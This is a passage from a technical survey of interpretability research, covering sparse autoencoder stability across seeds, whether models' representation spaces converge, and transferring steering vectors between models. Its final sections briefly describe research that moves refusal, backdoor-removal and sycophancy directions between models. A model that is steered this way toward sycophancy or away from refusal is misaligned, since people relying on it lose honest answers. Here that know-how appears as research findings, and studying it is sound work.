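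### How much depends on the training recipe

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared several autoencoder designs on the same layer. JumpReLU, in the table below, learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

| Design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
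| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

The L1 design is the most stable but reconstructs the activations least well. Longer training improves stability only up to a point. The unstable share of the 64-latent TopK design levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

A sparse autoencoder can achieve good reconstruction before its latents have settled. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B came close to the reconstruction quality of a 500-million-token reference with far less data. Yet only 2% of latents strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. The paper proves that the directions converge as data grows, provided that all the best solutions contain the same directions. If dictionaries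 with different directions are equally good, this guarantee doesn't apply, however much data there is.

A penalty on large weights can favor one dictionary over the others. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added such a penalty to TopK autoencoders for a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The proportion of live latents strictly shared across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, at one setting the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive, so the number of shared latents grew much less than the proportion did, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from shrinking the dictionary.

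### Unstable directions, reproducible subspaces

Individual unstable latents rarely reappear in other runs, but the region they occupy does. Gerasimov and colleagues found the few directions that best summarise one run's unstable latents. These directions approximated the unstable latents of other runs nearly as well as those of the original run. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions was also about as accurate on other runs as on the run it was trained on.

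This suggests that different runs learn different directions within the same subspace. The subspace is large, since the unstable latents effectively fill 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. It could contain many rings and curves, and much else.

### One ring, two sets of directions

A multidimensional feature can produce this pattern. Suppose a model represents a continuous cyclic property as an evenly filled circle of radius 1, and an autoencoder has three latents for it. Since latents can't be negative, three is the minimum needed to reach every point. One run places its directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another at 60°, 180° and 300°.

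Both runs can rebuild any point from the two directions on either side of it. For the point at 20°, whose coordinates are (0.94, 0.34), they use these combinations:

| Run | Directions used | Latent values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0° and 120° | 1.14 and 0.39 |
| B | 300° and 60° | 0.74 and 1.14 |

Both runs reconstruct every point exactly with at most two latents per point. The sum of the latents' values, averaged over the whole circle, is also the same, so neither TopK nor an L1 penalty favors one run over the other. But every direction in run A is at least 60° from every direction in run B, so the highest cosine between them is 0.5. By the 0.7 rule, the runs share no features, even though they represent the same circle in the same plane.

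The rule has the opposite problem when there are more latents. If each run has seven evenly spaced directions in a plane, every direction is within 26° of one in the other run, a cosine of at least 0.90. All seven would count as matches, even if one run's latents peaked halfway between the other's. Four evenly spaced directions are enough to guarantee a match at a cosine threshold of 0.7.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial 32-dimensional data with 80 features in general positions and 20 confined to a single plane. The 80 reappeared almost perfectly across seeds, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This supports the explanation, but different offsets within the plane can't be the only cause. If each run had spread 20 directions around the plane, each direction would nearly always have a close neighbour in another run, so the learned directions must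 have partly left the plane or bunched together.

If the true feature is a set of separate points, an autoencoder has less freedom in choosing directions. Gupta and colleagues argued that the weekday ring consists of seven distinct states. An autoencoder with one direction aligned to each day can represent each state with a single latent, whereas one with directions between the days would need two latents per state. Sparsity therefore favours the same seven directions in every run.

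### How autoencoders cover real manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an autoencoder can represent a manifold. In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents spans the manifold's subspace and is active for every point. In *shattering*, each latent covers a separate stretch of the manifold. In *dilution*, many latents cover overlapping stretches and are active together.

In one study, researchers trained five designs of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how well a limited number of latents could reconstruct each manifold. Reconstruction kept improving as they allowed more latents, well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, which indicates dilution. For weekdays, individual latents were selective for particular days. For years, some latents fired on years with the same last digit, and others carried information about the decade.

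Bhalla and colleagues conclude that latents naturally vary from seed to seed because a manifold has many equally valid coverings. Paulo and Belrose had already suggested something similar. This is plausible, but the link to familiar rings, such as those for days or years, is indirect. The unstable latents in GPT-2 mostly respond to word fragments and punctuation, and Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises in this way. A direct test would find the latents that cover a known continuous manifold in many runs and check whether they are the ones that fail to reappear.

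### Comparing autoencoders from two models

Two models' decoder directions lie in different spaces, so their cosine means nothing. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, made an early attempt to get around this:

1. They ran the same text through both models and paired each latent with the one in the other model whose activity correlated with it most.
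2. They discarded pairs that responded to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs without a shared word among their top five tokens, and cases where several latents had the same partner.
3. They compared the arrangement of the remaining decoder directions, treating each pair of latents as a matched pair of points.

One score was RSA, applied to distances between latents instead of between inputs. The other was SVCCA, a form of canonical correlation analysis that first drops low-variance directions and ignores stretching.

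SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA was 0.195 between middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Random pairings scored close to 0 on both. The gap between the scores suggests that the two models' arrangements of features are related by a linear map but have quite different shapes. Results for calendar words in two Pythia models were similar, with an SVCCA of 0.65 and an RSA of 0.09.

Month names were an exception, with an RSA of 0.76. This is consistent with both models arranging the months in a ring, but the score was computed from 32 latents for 12 names. If several latents respond to the same month and lie close together in both models, that alone would raise the score.

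### How filtering raises the score

After filtering, typically about 20% of the pairs remained, so a score of 0.70 describes the fifth of the dictionary that was easiest to match. Filtering can raise scores substantially. In a test on two autoencoders for the same one-layer model, removing pairs that responded to full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing pairs for randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73. For one pair of Pythia layers, removing latents that shared a partner raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35.

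Lan and colleagues used these filters because two latents that both fire on "!" may respond to entirely different sentences, so such pairs are often wrong. Their baseline shuffled the pairs after filtering, which shows that the pairing matters but not how much the selection contributed to the scores. As a better control, they also ran the whole procedure on a Pythia model with randomised weights. Only about 1% of pairs survived, and the scores were very low, so the filters alone don't produce high scores.

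The quality of the autoencoders can also affect the scores. Lan and colleagues trained two autoencoders with different seeds on each layer of one Pythia model, using relatively little data. The average SVCCA between each pair was 0.376, compared with 0.70 between the two Gemma models. A low score between two models might therefore reflect poor autoencoders instead of different features, so it can be interpreted only alongside the score for two seeds on the same model.

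Most of the pairs they compared also came from the same developer, because matching by activity required a shared tokeniser. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction by cutting text at points where all the tokenisers agree. They trained a single dictionary on four models of about a billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but all four shared one set of numbered latents.

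The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate autoencoders did. Its latents' activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of separately trained latents matched afterwards. Some of this agreement comes from the training objective, which rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding one model's activations from another's latents. A fairer test trains the dictionary on three models, freezes it, and then fits the fourth model to it. The dictionary still explained about 98% as much of the fourth model's variance as that model's own autoencoder did. These results show that a common set of latents can describe all four models well, but not that it is the only such set or that autoencoders trained separately on each model would learn it.

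### Do matched latents have the same effect?

Two latents can point in the same direction and still respond to different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested matches by their effects, using the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained five autoencoders per setting on the same model, removed (or "ablated") one latent's contribution, and recorded the change $\delta$ in the model's output. Li then did the same with its matched latent from another seed, which gave a change $\delta'$. The pair passed if

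$$\frac{\sum\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2}\le 0.25$$

The pass rate was 12% in layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% in layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% in layer 11 of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used autoencoders with random decoder directions. The matches are therefore far better than chance, but cosine similarity overstates how good they are. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 512 pairs had encoder and decoder cosines that both exceeded 0.7, and 208 of those pairs failed.

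The reason is visible in the same error measured at the layer where the latent is removed:

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine of the decoder directions, $\rho$ measures how closely the two latents' activity agrees across inputs, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even with the best $r$, the error is $1-c^2\rho^2$, so it can't fall to 0.25 unless $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 always fails at this layer, even if both latents fire on exactly the same inputs. The error at this layer correctly predicted the result at the output for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

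Li also tried replacing a latent with a weighted sum of all the other run's latents, which rescued at most 11 of the poorly matched pairs in any setting. The two runs could still share a subspace, because this kind of replacement also works poorly in the ring example. There, the best weighted sum of run B's contributions misses about 64% of what a single latent in run A contributes, because the latents switch on over different stretches of the circle. But removing all three latents in either run removes exactly the same circle. Removing whole groups of latents would therefore be a better test of whether two runs share a multidimensional feature.

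Li's experiment compares seeds on one model, while Ognev and colleagues studied latents shared across models. They scored each latent's relation to the input and its effect on the output. Between models, these scores had average correlations of 0.52 and 0.48, compared with about 0.9 for scores of how clearly a description fitted the latent. The same latent can therefore have a similar meaning in two models but a different role in their computations.

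### Directions or subspaces?

Comparing single latents is the wrong test for a feature that needs several dimensions. A latent's direction may depend on the seed, and its effect may have no counterpart in another run even when the whole feature does. Comparing subspaces is better but still not enough, because two models can arrange a feature's values differently within its subspace. We can also learn little about any particular feature from a subspace as large as the one GPT-2's unstable latents occupy.

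Comparisons between runs should use the set of points that a group of latents represents together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, but Bhalla and colleagues found that this failed to separate the latents for colours, days and temperatures. Grouping latents by whether they tend to fire together or tend not to worked better. Projecting the activations onto the subspace spanned by the group's decoder directions recovered the manifold's shape most faithfully.

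Researchers could do this separately in each model and compare the resulting points, value by value, using Procrustes distance or CKA. Repeating this with new autoencoder seeds would show how much of any difference comes from the autoencoders. For one-dimensional features, comparing single directions is still reasonable if the latents reappear across seeds and respond to the same inputs.

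## Do whole representation spaces converge, or only local neighbourhoods?

Rings, helices and groups of latents occupy a small part of a model's activation space. Some researchers claim that whole activation spaces become more alike as models improve. Separately trained language models arrange sentences in broadly similar ways, but whether the similarity grows with capability depends on how researchers measure it. Neither result shows whether two models share a particular ring.

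### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging towards one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the models supposedly recover the world that produced them.

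Their measure is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input $i$, list the $k$ inputs closest to it in model $X$ and the $k$ closest in model $Y$, and take the average share that the lists have in common:

$$s=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

For the seven days of the week with $k=2$, each day's nearest neighbours on a regular circle are the days before and after it. Stretching the circle into the 2:1 ellipse used earlier changes one neighbour for two of the days, so the overlap is 12/14, or 0.86. The two-step circle, on which Monday sits between Thursday and Friday, scores 0. The measure depends only on which inputs are close, so two models can score 1 even if their distances differ.

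Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image models. Those that did well on more of a benchmark's tasks were more similar to one another. They then compared language models with image models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The image model processed the picture, the language model processed the caption, and each pair counted as one input. Language models that predicted text better had more neighbours in common with the image models.

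However, the overlap reached only 0.16. With $k=10$ and 1,024 pairs, about 1.6 of every ten neighbours agreed, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference between the models.

They suggest that convergence happens because fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, because larger models are more likely to find the best solution, and because networks favour simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument close to the co-occurrence theory of the month ring. For certain models that learn to tell whether two observations occurred together, the best representation has inner products equal, up to a constant, to

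$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If every event produces exactly one image and one sentence, and either one is enough to identify the event, then images and sentences have the same co-occurrence statistics. Models trained on images and models trained on text then learn the same inner products. Colours fit this prediction fairly well, since co-occurrence in images and in text both give layouts that resemble human colour perception.

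Captions leave out most of what a picture contains, so the assumption fails in practice. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions increased agreement, as the theory suggests.

### Why larger models score higher by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can appear more alike simply because they are wider and deeper.

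The width problem is the small-sample trap behind debiased CKA, now at the scale of whole models. Suppose two representations are independent, with widths $d_x$ and $d_y$ and uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1. Their cross-covariance matrix, $C=X^\top Y/(n-1)$, would be zero given unlimited inputs. In a finite sample each entry has an expected square of $1/(n-1)$, and there are $d_xd_y$ entries, so

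$$E\,\|C\|_F^2=\frac{d_xd_y}{n-1}$$

After normalisation, this gives CKA a chance level of order $d/n$ when the width $d$ is small compared with the number of inputs $n$. By the approximation given earlier, random data with 1,024 inputs would score about 0.43 at width 768 and 0.89 at width 8,192. Real activations vary in fewer effective directions, so their chance levels are lower, but they still depend on width. Among image models from the same families, the correction to CKA correlated at 0.88 with the two models' combined width.

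Neighbour overlap has a chance level of $k/(n-1)$, which doesn't depend on width. For $k=10$ and 1,024 inputs, it is just under 0.01.

Width also inflates the similarity score when two representations really are related. Gröger and colleagues construct two partly related representations with a true CKA of $\rho^2$, and prove that the measured CKA approaches 1 as both become wider while the inputs stay the same. With $\rho=0.5$, for example, the measured CKA still approaches 1, although the true value is only 0.25.

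The depth problem comes from reporting the best score over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 32-layer models have 1,024. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best would lie about 2.6 standard deviations above the average in the first case and 3.2 in the second. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real increase is smaller, but a high score is still more likely to occur by chance with deeper models.

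### The shuffling correction

Null calibration removes both effects by putting unrelated pairings through the same procedure:

1. Score every pair of layers and keep the best score, $s$.
2. Shuffle one model's inputs, so that each picture is paired with some other picture's caption. Use the same shuffle for all of that model's layers.
3. Score every pair of layers again and keep the best score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times.
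5. Sort the true score together with the shuffled ones, and find the threshold $\tau$ at the 95th percentile.
6. Report $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or 0 if this is negative.

With only 19 shuffles there are 20 scores, and the threshold is the 19th from the bottom. If the true score is the highest, $\tau$ is the highest shuffled score. Some invented numbers show how this can change a comparison:

| Comparison | True best score | Highest shuffled score | Calibrated score |
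| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CKA, small model | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| CKA, large model | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Neighbour overlap, small model | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Neighbour overlap, large model | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The larger model has higher raw CKA but lower calibrated CKA. Calibration hardly changes neighbour overlap, because the overlap expected by chance is low for both models.

### What survived

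Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs, made up of 12 language models and 17 image models. For each measure, they correlated the score with the language model's capability:

| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
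| Neighbour overlap, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's student, is that models are converging only on which inputs are near each other. Comparisons between video and language models gave the same pattern.

After the correction, all 204 pairs still scored above chance on both global and local measures. The global trend halved for linear CKA and vanished for the debiased version. The language models came from early families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and the first LLaMA), so the trend may differ among current models.

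Gröger and colleagues also report that models don't agree on local distances. They used a version of CKA that replaces inner products with $\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is close to 0 unless two inputs are very near each other. At $\sigma=0.1$, raw scores were close to 1, but calibrated scores were about 0. The test may have had little power to find agreement at this setting. Two inputs 0.5 apart get a weight of only 0.000004, so if most distances are at least that large, each model's table of pairwise weights has ones on the diagonal and almost nothing elsewhere. Two such tables look alike however the inputs are paired. At $\sigma=0.5$ and above, they found significant agreement.

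### Scale or distances?

Unlike neighbour overlap, CKA covers the whole space and uses distances or inner products rather than just the identities of neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences on the same 204 pairs.

They needed a global measure that ignores distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that joins all $n$ inputs into one network. Its $n-1$ links are the ones at which separate pieces of the point cloud merge in persistent homology. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After calibration, this score rose with capability, as neighbour overlap did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 across the model pairs.

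They then added distances to both measures. Each shared link counts in proportion to how well the two models agree on its length:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X-\log D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the link's lengths after rescaling each model's distances, and $\tau$ now sets how strict the comparison is.

| $\tau$ | Weight if lengths differ by 10% | Local score kept | Global score kept |
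| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores fell at similar rates locally and globally, so You and colleagues conclude that the important distinction is between relations and distances rather than between local and global. They acknowledge that a fall is inevitable, because at $\tau=0.01$ two lengths must agree to within about 1% to count for much. Better evidence for their conclusion is that the rise in scores with capability also flattened as the comparison became stricter. The first two rows suggest that the lengths of shared links typically differ by roughly 10% to 20%. Distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar anyway, so this agreement may be weaker evidence of convergence than it seems.

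The evidence for global convergence from minimum spanning trees is weaker than it looks, because the tree score mostly measures neighbour overlap with $k=1$. *From Plato to Aristotle* points out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the pairs it examined, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The trees also shared more of the other links than chance predicts, but no trend with model size was established.

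### Problems with the correction and the test set

*From Plato to Aristotle* also argues that the correction itself can remove a real global trend. The best shuffled score may come from a different pair of layers than the best true score. If a larger model has even one layer with many effective dimensions, that layer can raise the threshold for the whole model. For the first LLaMA models, calibration turned a correlation of 0.68 between CKA and size into −0.85, and this drop was predictable from each model's features alone. When fixed layers were compared instead, either halfway through the model or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. On this evidence, whether language and vision converge globally remains open.

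*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that neighbour overlap collapses on larger test sets when $k$ stays fixed, and concluded that models share only coarse structure. But with $k=10$, the neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 inputs and the closest 0.01% of 100,000. A larger test set therefore makes the comparison finer, so small differences between models change more of the neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* found that overlap stayed nearly stable when $k$ grew in proportion to the test set, so keeping $k$ fixed explains at least part of the collapse. Interpreting a neighbour score therefore requires knowing what fraction of inputs count as neighbours.

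### Language models compared with each other

Except for Huh and colleagues' comparison among image models, these results compare a text model with an image or video model. Agreement is much higher when both models process text. *The Shared Substrate of Modern Encoders* (Radwan, 2026) compared Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Qwen3. Radwan ran each model on 5,000 sentences from film reviews and averaged the tokens' activations at the middle layer. CKA restricted to 200 principal directions gave a median score of 0.907 after calibration, and the lowest score was 0.834. Sentences from Wikipedia gave almost the same result. The median between these language models and four image models was 0.04.

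This doesn't contradict Gröger and colleagues, whose objection is about a trend across model sizes and mostly about pairs of models from different modalities. Six models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters can show that agreement is high, but not whether it grows with model size. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) likewise reports that agreement between models of the same modality is highest for language.

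The calibration was also easy to pass here. With 200 directions and 5,000 inputs, random data would score only about 0.04, so there was little inflation to remove. Radwan found that the score stayed flat as the number of sentences grew, which confirms that it isn't a small-sample effect.

The 0.907 could still come from a single shared direction. Radwan reports that the global agreement that survives calibration among the language models consists of one dominant direction, and the earlier weekday example showed that one strong shared direction can push CKA to 0.98 even when everything else differs. This direction could plausibly track sentence length, because the first token's activation in a language model is often far larger than any other, and averaging over a sentence divides it by the number of tokens. All six models could then order the sentences by length along their strongest direction.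 Radwan's comparison between trained and untrained models, which had a median of 0.041, doesn't exclude this, because untrained models may not have such large first-token activations. Comparing sentences of equal length, or leaving out the first token, would test this explanation.

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, found more moderate agreement, with an average RSA score of about 0.53 across 16 models. They compared sentence averages near the last layer, using web text. Some of the models were BERT-type encoders, which learn to fill in missing words. Including them probably lowered the average, because Radwan found a median of only 0.39 between such models and ordinary language models.

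They then repeated RSA with only pairs of sentences that were close together in at least one model. When each sentence's neighbourhood covered 0.5% of the sentences, the correlation was about 0.10. It rose to 0.31 at 20% and approached 0.53 as the neighbourhoods grew further. The broad layout of sentences is therefore much more similar across these models than the arrangement of similar sentences.

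Two features of the measure exaggerate the contrast. Close pairs have a narrow range of distances, so the same amount of noise lowers their correlation more. Selecting pairs that are close in either model also biases the local score downwards, since a selected pair that is far apart in one model must be close in the other. In Wu and Khosla's simulation, shuffling the points within each cluster gave a local score of −0.16 instead of 0. A second version of the measure avoids this selection bias by weighting pairs smoothly by their closeness in both models, and it gave the same pattern.

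Weak local agreement need not contradict the Aristotelian hypothesis because, as Wu and Khosla note, the two findings answer different questions. Neighbour overlap can rise steadily with capability and still be low, as the measured value of 0.16 was. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares vectors describing how sensitive a model's output is to its activations. When the comparison was restricted to language models from different families, debiased CKA and chance-corrected neighbour overlap gave the same ordering of alignment across depth and scale.

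*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems and reports that models with similar representations can still reason differently.

### How much depends on the training data

Models from different companies learn from similar web text, which could account for much of their agreement. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026) varied the training text while keeping the architecture, tokeniser and training recipe fixed. Parra trained 25 GPT-2 small models, five seeds on each of five kinds of text: simple English stories, Python, C functions, and the same C functions translated into assembly language and into machine code. All 25 then processed the same English passages. The table gives linear CKA between models in the later two thirds of the layers.

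| Models compared | CKA |
| --- | --- |
| Stories, different seeds | 0.90 |
| Machine code, different seeds | 0.86 |
| C, different seeds | 0.81 |
| Python, different seeds | 0.71 |
| Assembly, different seeds | 0.69 |
| Untrained, different seeds | 0.67 |
| C and assembly | 0.62 |
| Stories and code (average) | about 0.51 |
| Python and C | 0.50 |
| Python and machine code | 0.23 |

Changing the seed has much less effect than changing the corpus. Models trained on stories and on code agree less with each other than untrained models do. C and assembly are the most similar pair of corpora, which is consistent with their containing the same programs, although machine code contains those programs too. This is good evidence that whole-space similarity depends on training data, at least for small models and very different corpora. We can't infer from it how much models trained on two companies'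 overlapping collections of web text would differ. The test passages were also in English, which most of the code models had hardly seen, and the number of passes over the training data varied from about a third for assembly to nearly seven for Python.

Untrained models have a baseline score of 0.67. They share a tokeniser and an architecture, so similar inputs produce similar activations before any training. Agreement among the Python and assembly models is barely higher.

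The machine-code models' high score of 0.86 describes agreement on only two or three directions. Parra estimated the number of effective dimensions with the participation ratio, which is the square of the summed variances along the principal directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. The ratio equals $m$ if $m$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none. It was about 26 for the story models in the later layers but only two or three for the machine-code models.

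### Why none of this settles whether a ring is shared

A weekday ring can carry a tiny share of a model's variance. Suppose it carries 1%, split equally between two axes, while 26 equally strong directions carry the rest. If two models share the 26 directions exactly but arrange the weekdays in unrelated ways, their CKA is

$$\frac{0.99^2/26}{0.99^2/26+0.01^2/2}=0.999$$

If the models share the ring exactly and nothing else, the score is 0.001. It is this low because the ring has little weight in the score, and calibration can't help because it corrects only for chance agreement.

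The ring is even harder to detect with ordinary test sentences. Few of them mention a weekday, and averaging over tokens dilutes the weekday's signal in those that do. In a 20-token sentence, averaging scales a weekday's vector by 1/20 and therefore its variance by 1/400.

Neighbour overlap gives every input equal weight, but most inputs have nothing to do with weekdays, and the neighbours of those that do depend mainly on the rest of the sentence. Even a local measure restricted to relevant inputs could disagree with a global one. Wu and Khosla's simulation placed 20 points in five clusters, like five concepts with four values each. When two models arranged the points identically within each cluster but put the clusters in different places, local agreement was perfect but global RSA was only 0.14. When the clusters stayed in place and the points within them moved, global RSA was 0.93. Two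 language models could therefore have low global RSA even if they shared every calendar ring, or high global RSA even if they shared none.

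## Can a direction found in one model steer another?

Steering is a stricter test than similarity because two models can arrange the same inputs in the same way even if only one of them uses the arrangement. Researchers take a vector that changes the first model's output in a known way, map it into the second model's activation space, add it there, and check whether the second model's output changes in the same way. If it does, the later layers of both models respond similarly to corresponding directions.

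Even within one model, a direction that detects a concept well may be poor at steering it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared two truthfulness directions in three language models. The first was the direction that best detected true answers, and the second was the mean difference, which is the average activation for true answers minus the average for false ones. The first shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the second.

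Steering can also fail between models that look almost identical. Rotations let McCann reuse autoencoders between copies of Pythia-70m, but steering vectors transferred with the same rotations had the opposite of their intended effect. In a much smaller transformer, steering vectors transferred successfully when shared output weights fixed the vectors' direction.

A common score for a carried vector is its recovery, which compares its effect with that of the second model's own vector:

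$$R=\frac{E_{\text{carried}}-E_0}{E_{\text{own}}-E_0}$$

For example, $E$ might be the share of harmless requests the model refuses, and $E_0$ the share it refuses without steering. If the model's own vector raises refusals from 0% to 80% and the carried vector raises them to 60%, recovery is 75%. A random vector of the same length serves as a control, since adding a large enough vector in any direction can disrupt a model's behavior.

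### Model stitching

Model stitching runs an input through the first layers of model A, maps the activation into model B's space, and lets B's remaining layers finish the computation. The map is usually affine, meaning a matrix plus an offset: $h\mapsto hP+b$. A steering vector $\delta$ needs only the matrix, because the offset cancels:

$$\big[(h+\delta)P+b\big]-\big[hP+b\big]=\delta P$$

Training the map on the stitched network's final loss can produce a misleading fit. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that such maps feed B activations unlike any it normally receives, and can make a layer appear more similar to other layers than to itself. Training the map to reproduce B's activations is safer, but *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes that this penalises errors even in directions that have no effect on B's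 later layers. As a compromise, it trains the stitched network to reproduce B's activations at the later layers too.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, matched activations directly. They trained one map from a small model to a larger one and another map back, with a penalty when one map failed to undo the other. The table shows the loss in predicting the next token (lower is better).

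| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Every stitched network predicts worse than either of the models it combines, although the network that stitches GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium almost matches GPT-2 small. For Gemma, the 2B-into-9B network typically gives the correct token about 40% of the probability that the 9B model would.

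The same maps can also transfer a whole sparse autoencoder from a small model to a larger one. Chen and colleagues mapped the larger model's activations down, applied the small model's autoencoder, and mapped the result back up. This worked better than chance but worse than an autoencoder trained on the larger model. One reason is that the transferred autoencoder can read and write only as many dimensions of the larger model's activations as the small model has. Using it as a starting point for further training cut the computation needed to reach high reconstruction quality by 30–50%.

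They also transferred steering vectors that make Gemma answer in another language. These worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, and they tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

To see which autoencoder features transfer badly, the researchers rewrote sentences to change their meaning but keep their structure. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A structural feature, such as one for the last comma in a list, fires on both sentences, while a semantic feature, such as one for food, fires on only one. In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Some features kept their function, including one that turns off an attention head. In the larger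 model, that feature also turned on another head, which suggests its role had partly changed.

All these pairs came from one model family and shared a tokeniser and training data, so they provide little evidence about models from different developers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trained a dictionary jointly on two models from different developers, Llama 3.1 8B and a Qwen model, and used it to transfer a sycophancy vector from Llama to Qwen. The Qwen model then showed similar sycophancy.

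### How the map's training data decides the result

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) proposed that models trained on the same data combine a universal set of features, so an affine map should connect their activation spaces. They found that steering vectors could keep their meaning when transferred from small models to large ones. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) transferred vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off, between models of up to 3 billion parameters. They trained their maps on each task's data.

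*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) concluded from tests on four models that transfer depends on the architecture. In Syed (2026), a misalignment direction carried over from another model changed behaviour about as much as random directions did.

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) traced much of this variation to the inputs used to fit the map. They mapped refusal directions between 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. A refusal direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, and adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests. They fitted the maps with ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights.

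| Inputs used to fit the map | Refusal steering recovered |
| --- | --- |
| School maths problems only | 2% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% |
| Ordinary questions plus harmful and harmless requests from other datasets | 88% |
| Ordinary questions plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests | 102% |
| None (random direction) | 1% |

The penalty explains the pattern. Suppose that a linear map does connect the two models, and that the source activations have a total squared spread of $s$ along one of their principal directions. Ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ then carries a vector along that direction at

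$$\frac{s}{s+\lambda}$$

of its correct length. If $s=9\lambda$, the vector keeps 90% of its length, and if the fitting inputs never vary along the direction, it vanishes. Harmful and harmless requests differ in ways that maths problems don't, so a map fitted on maths problems loses the refusal direction.

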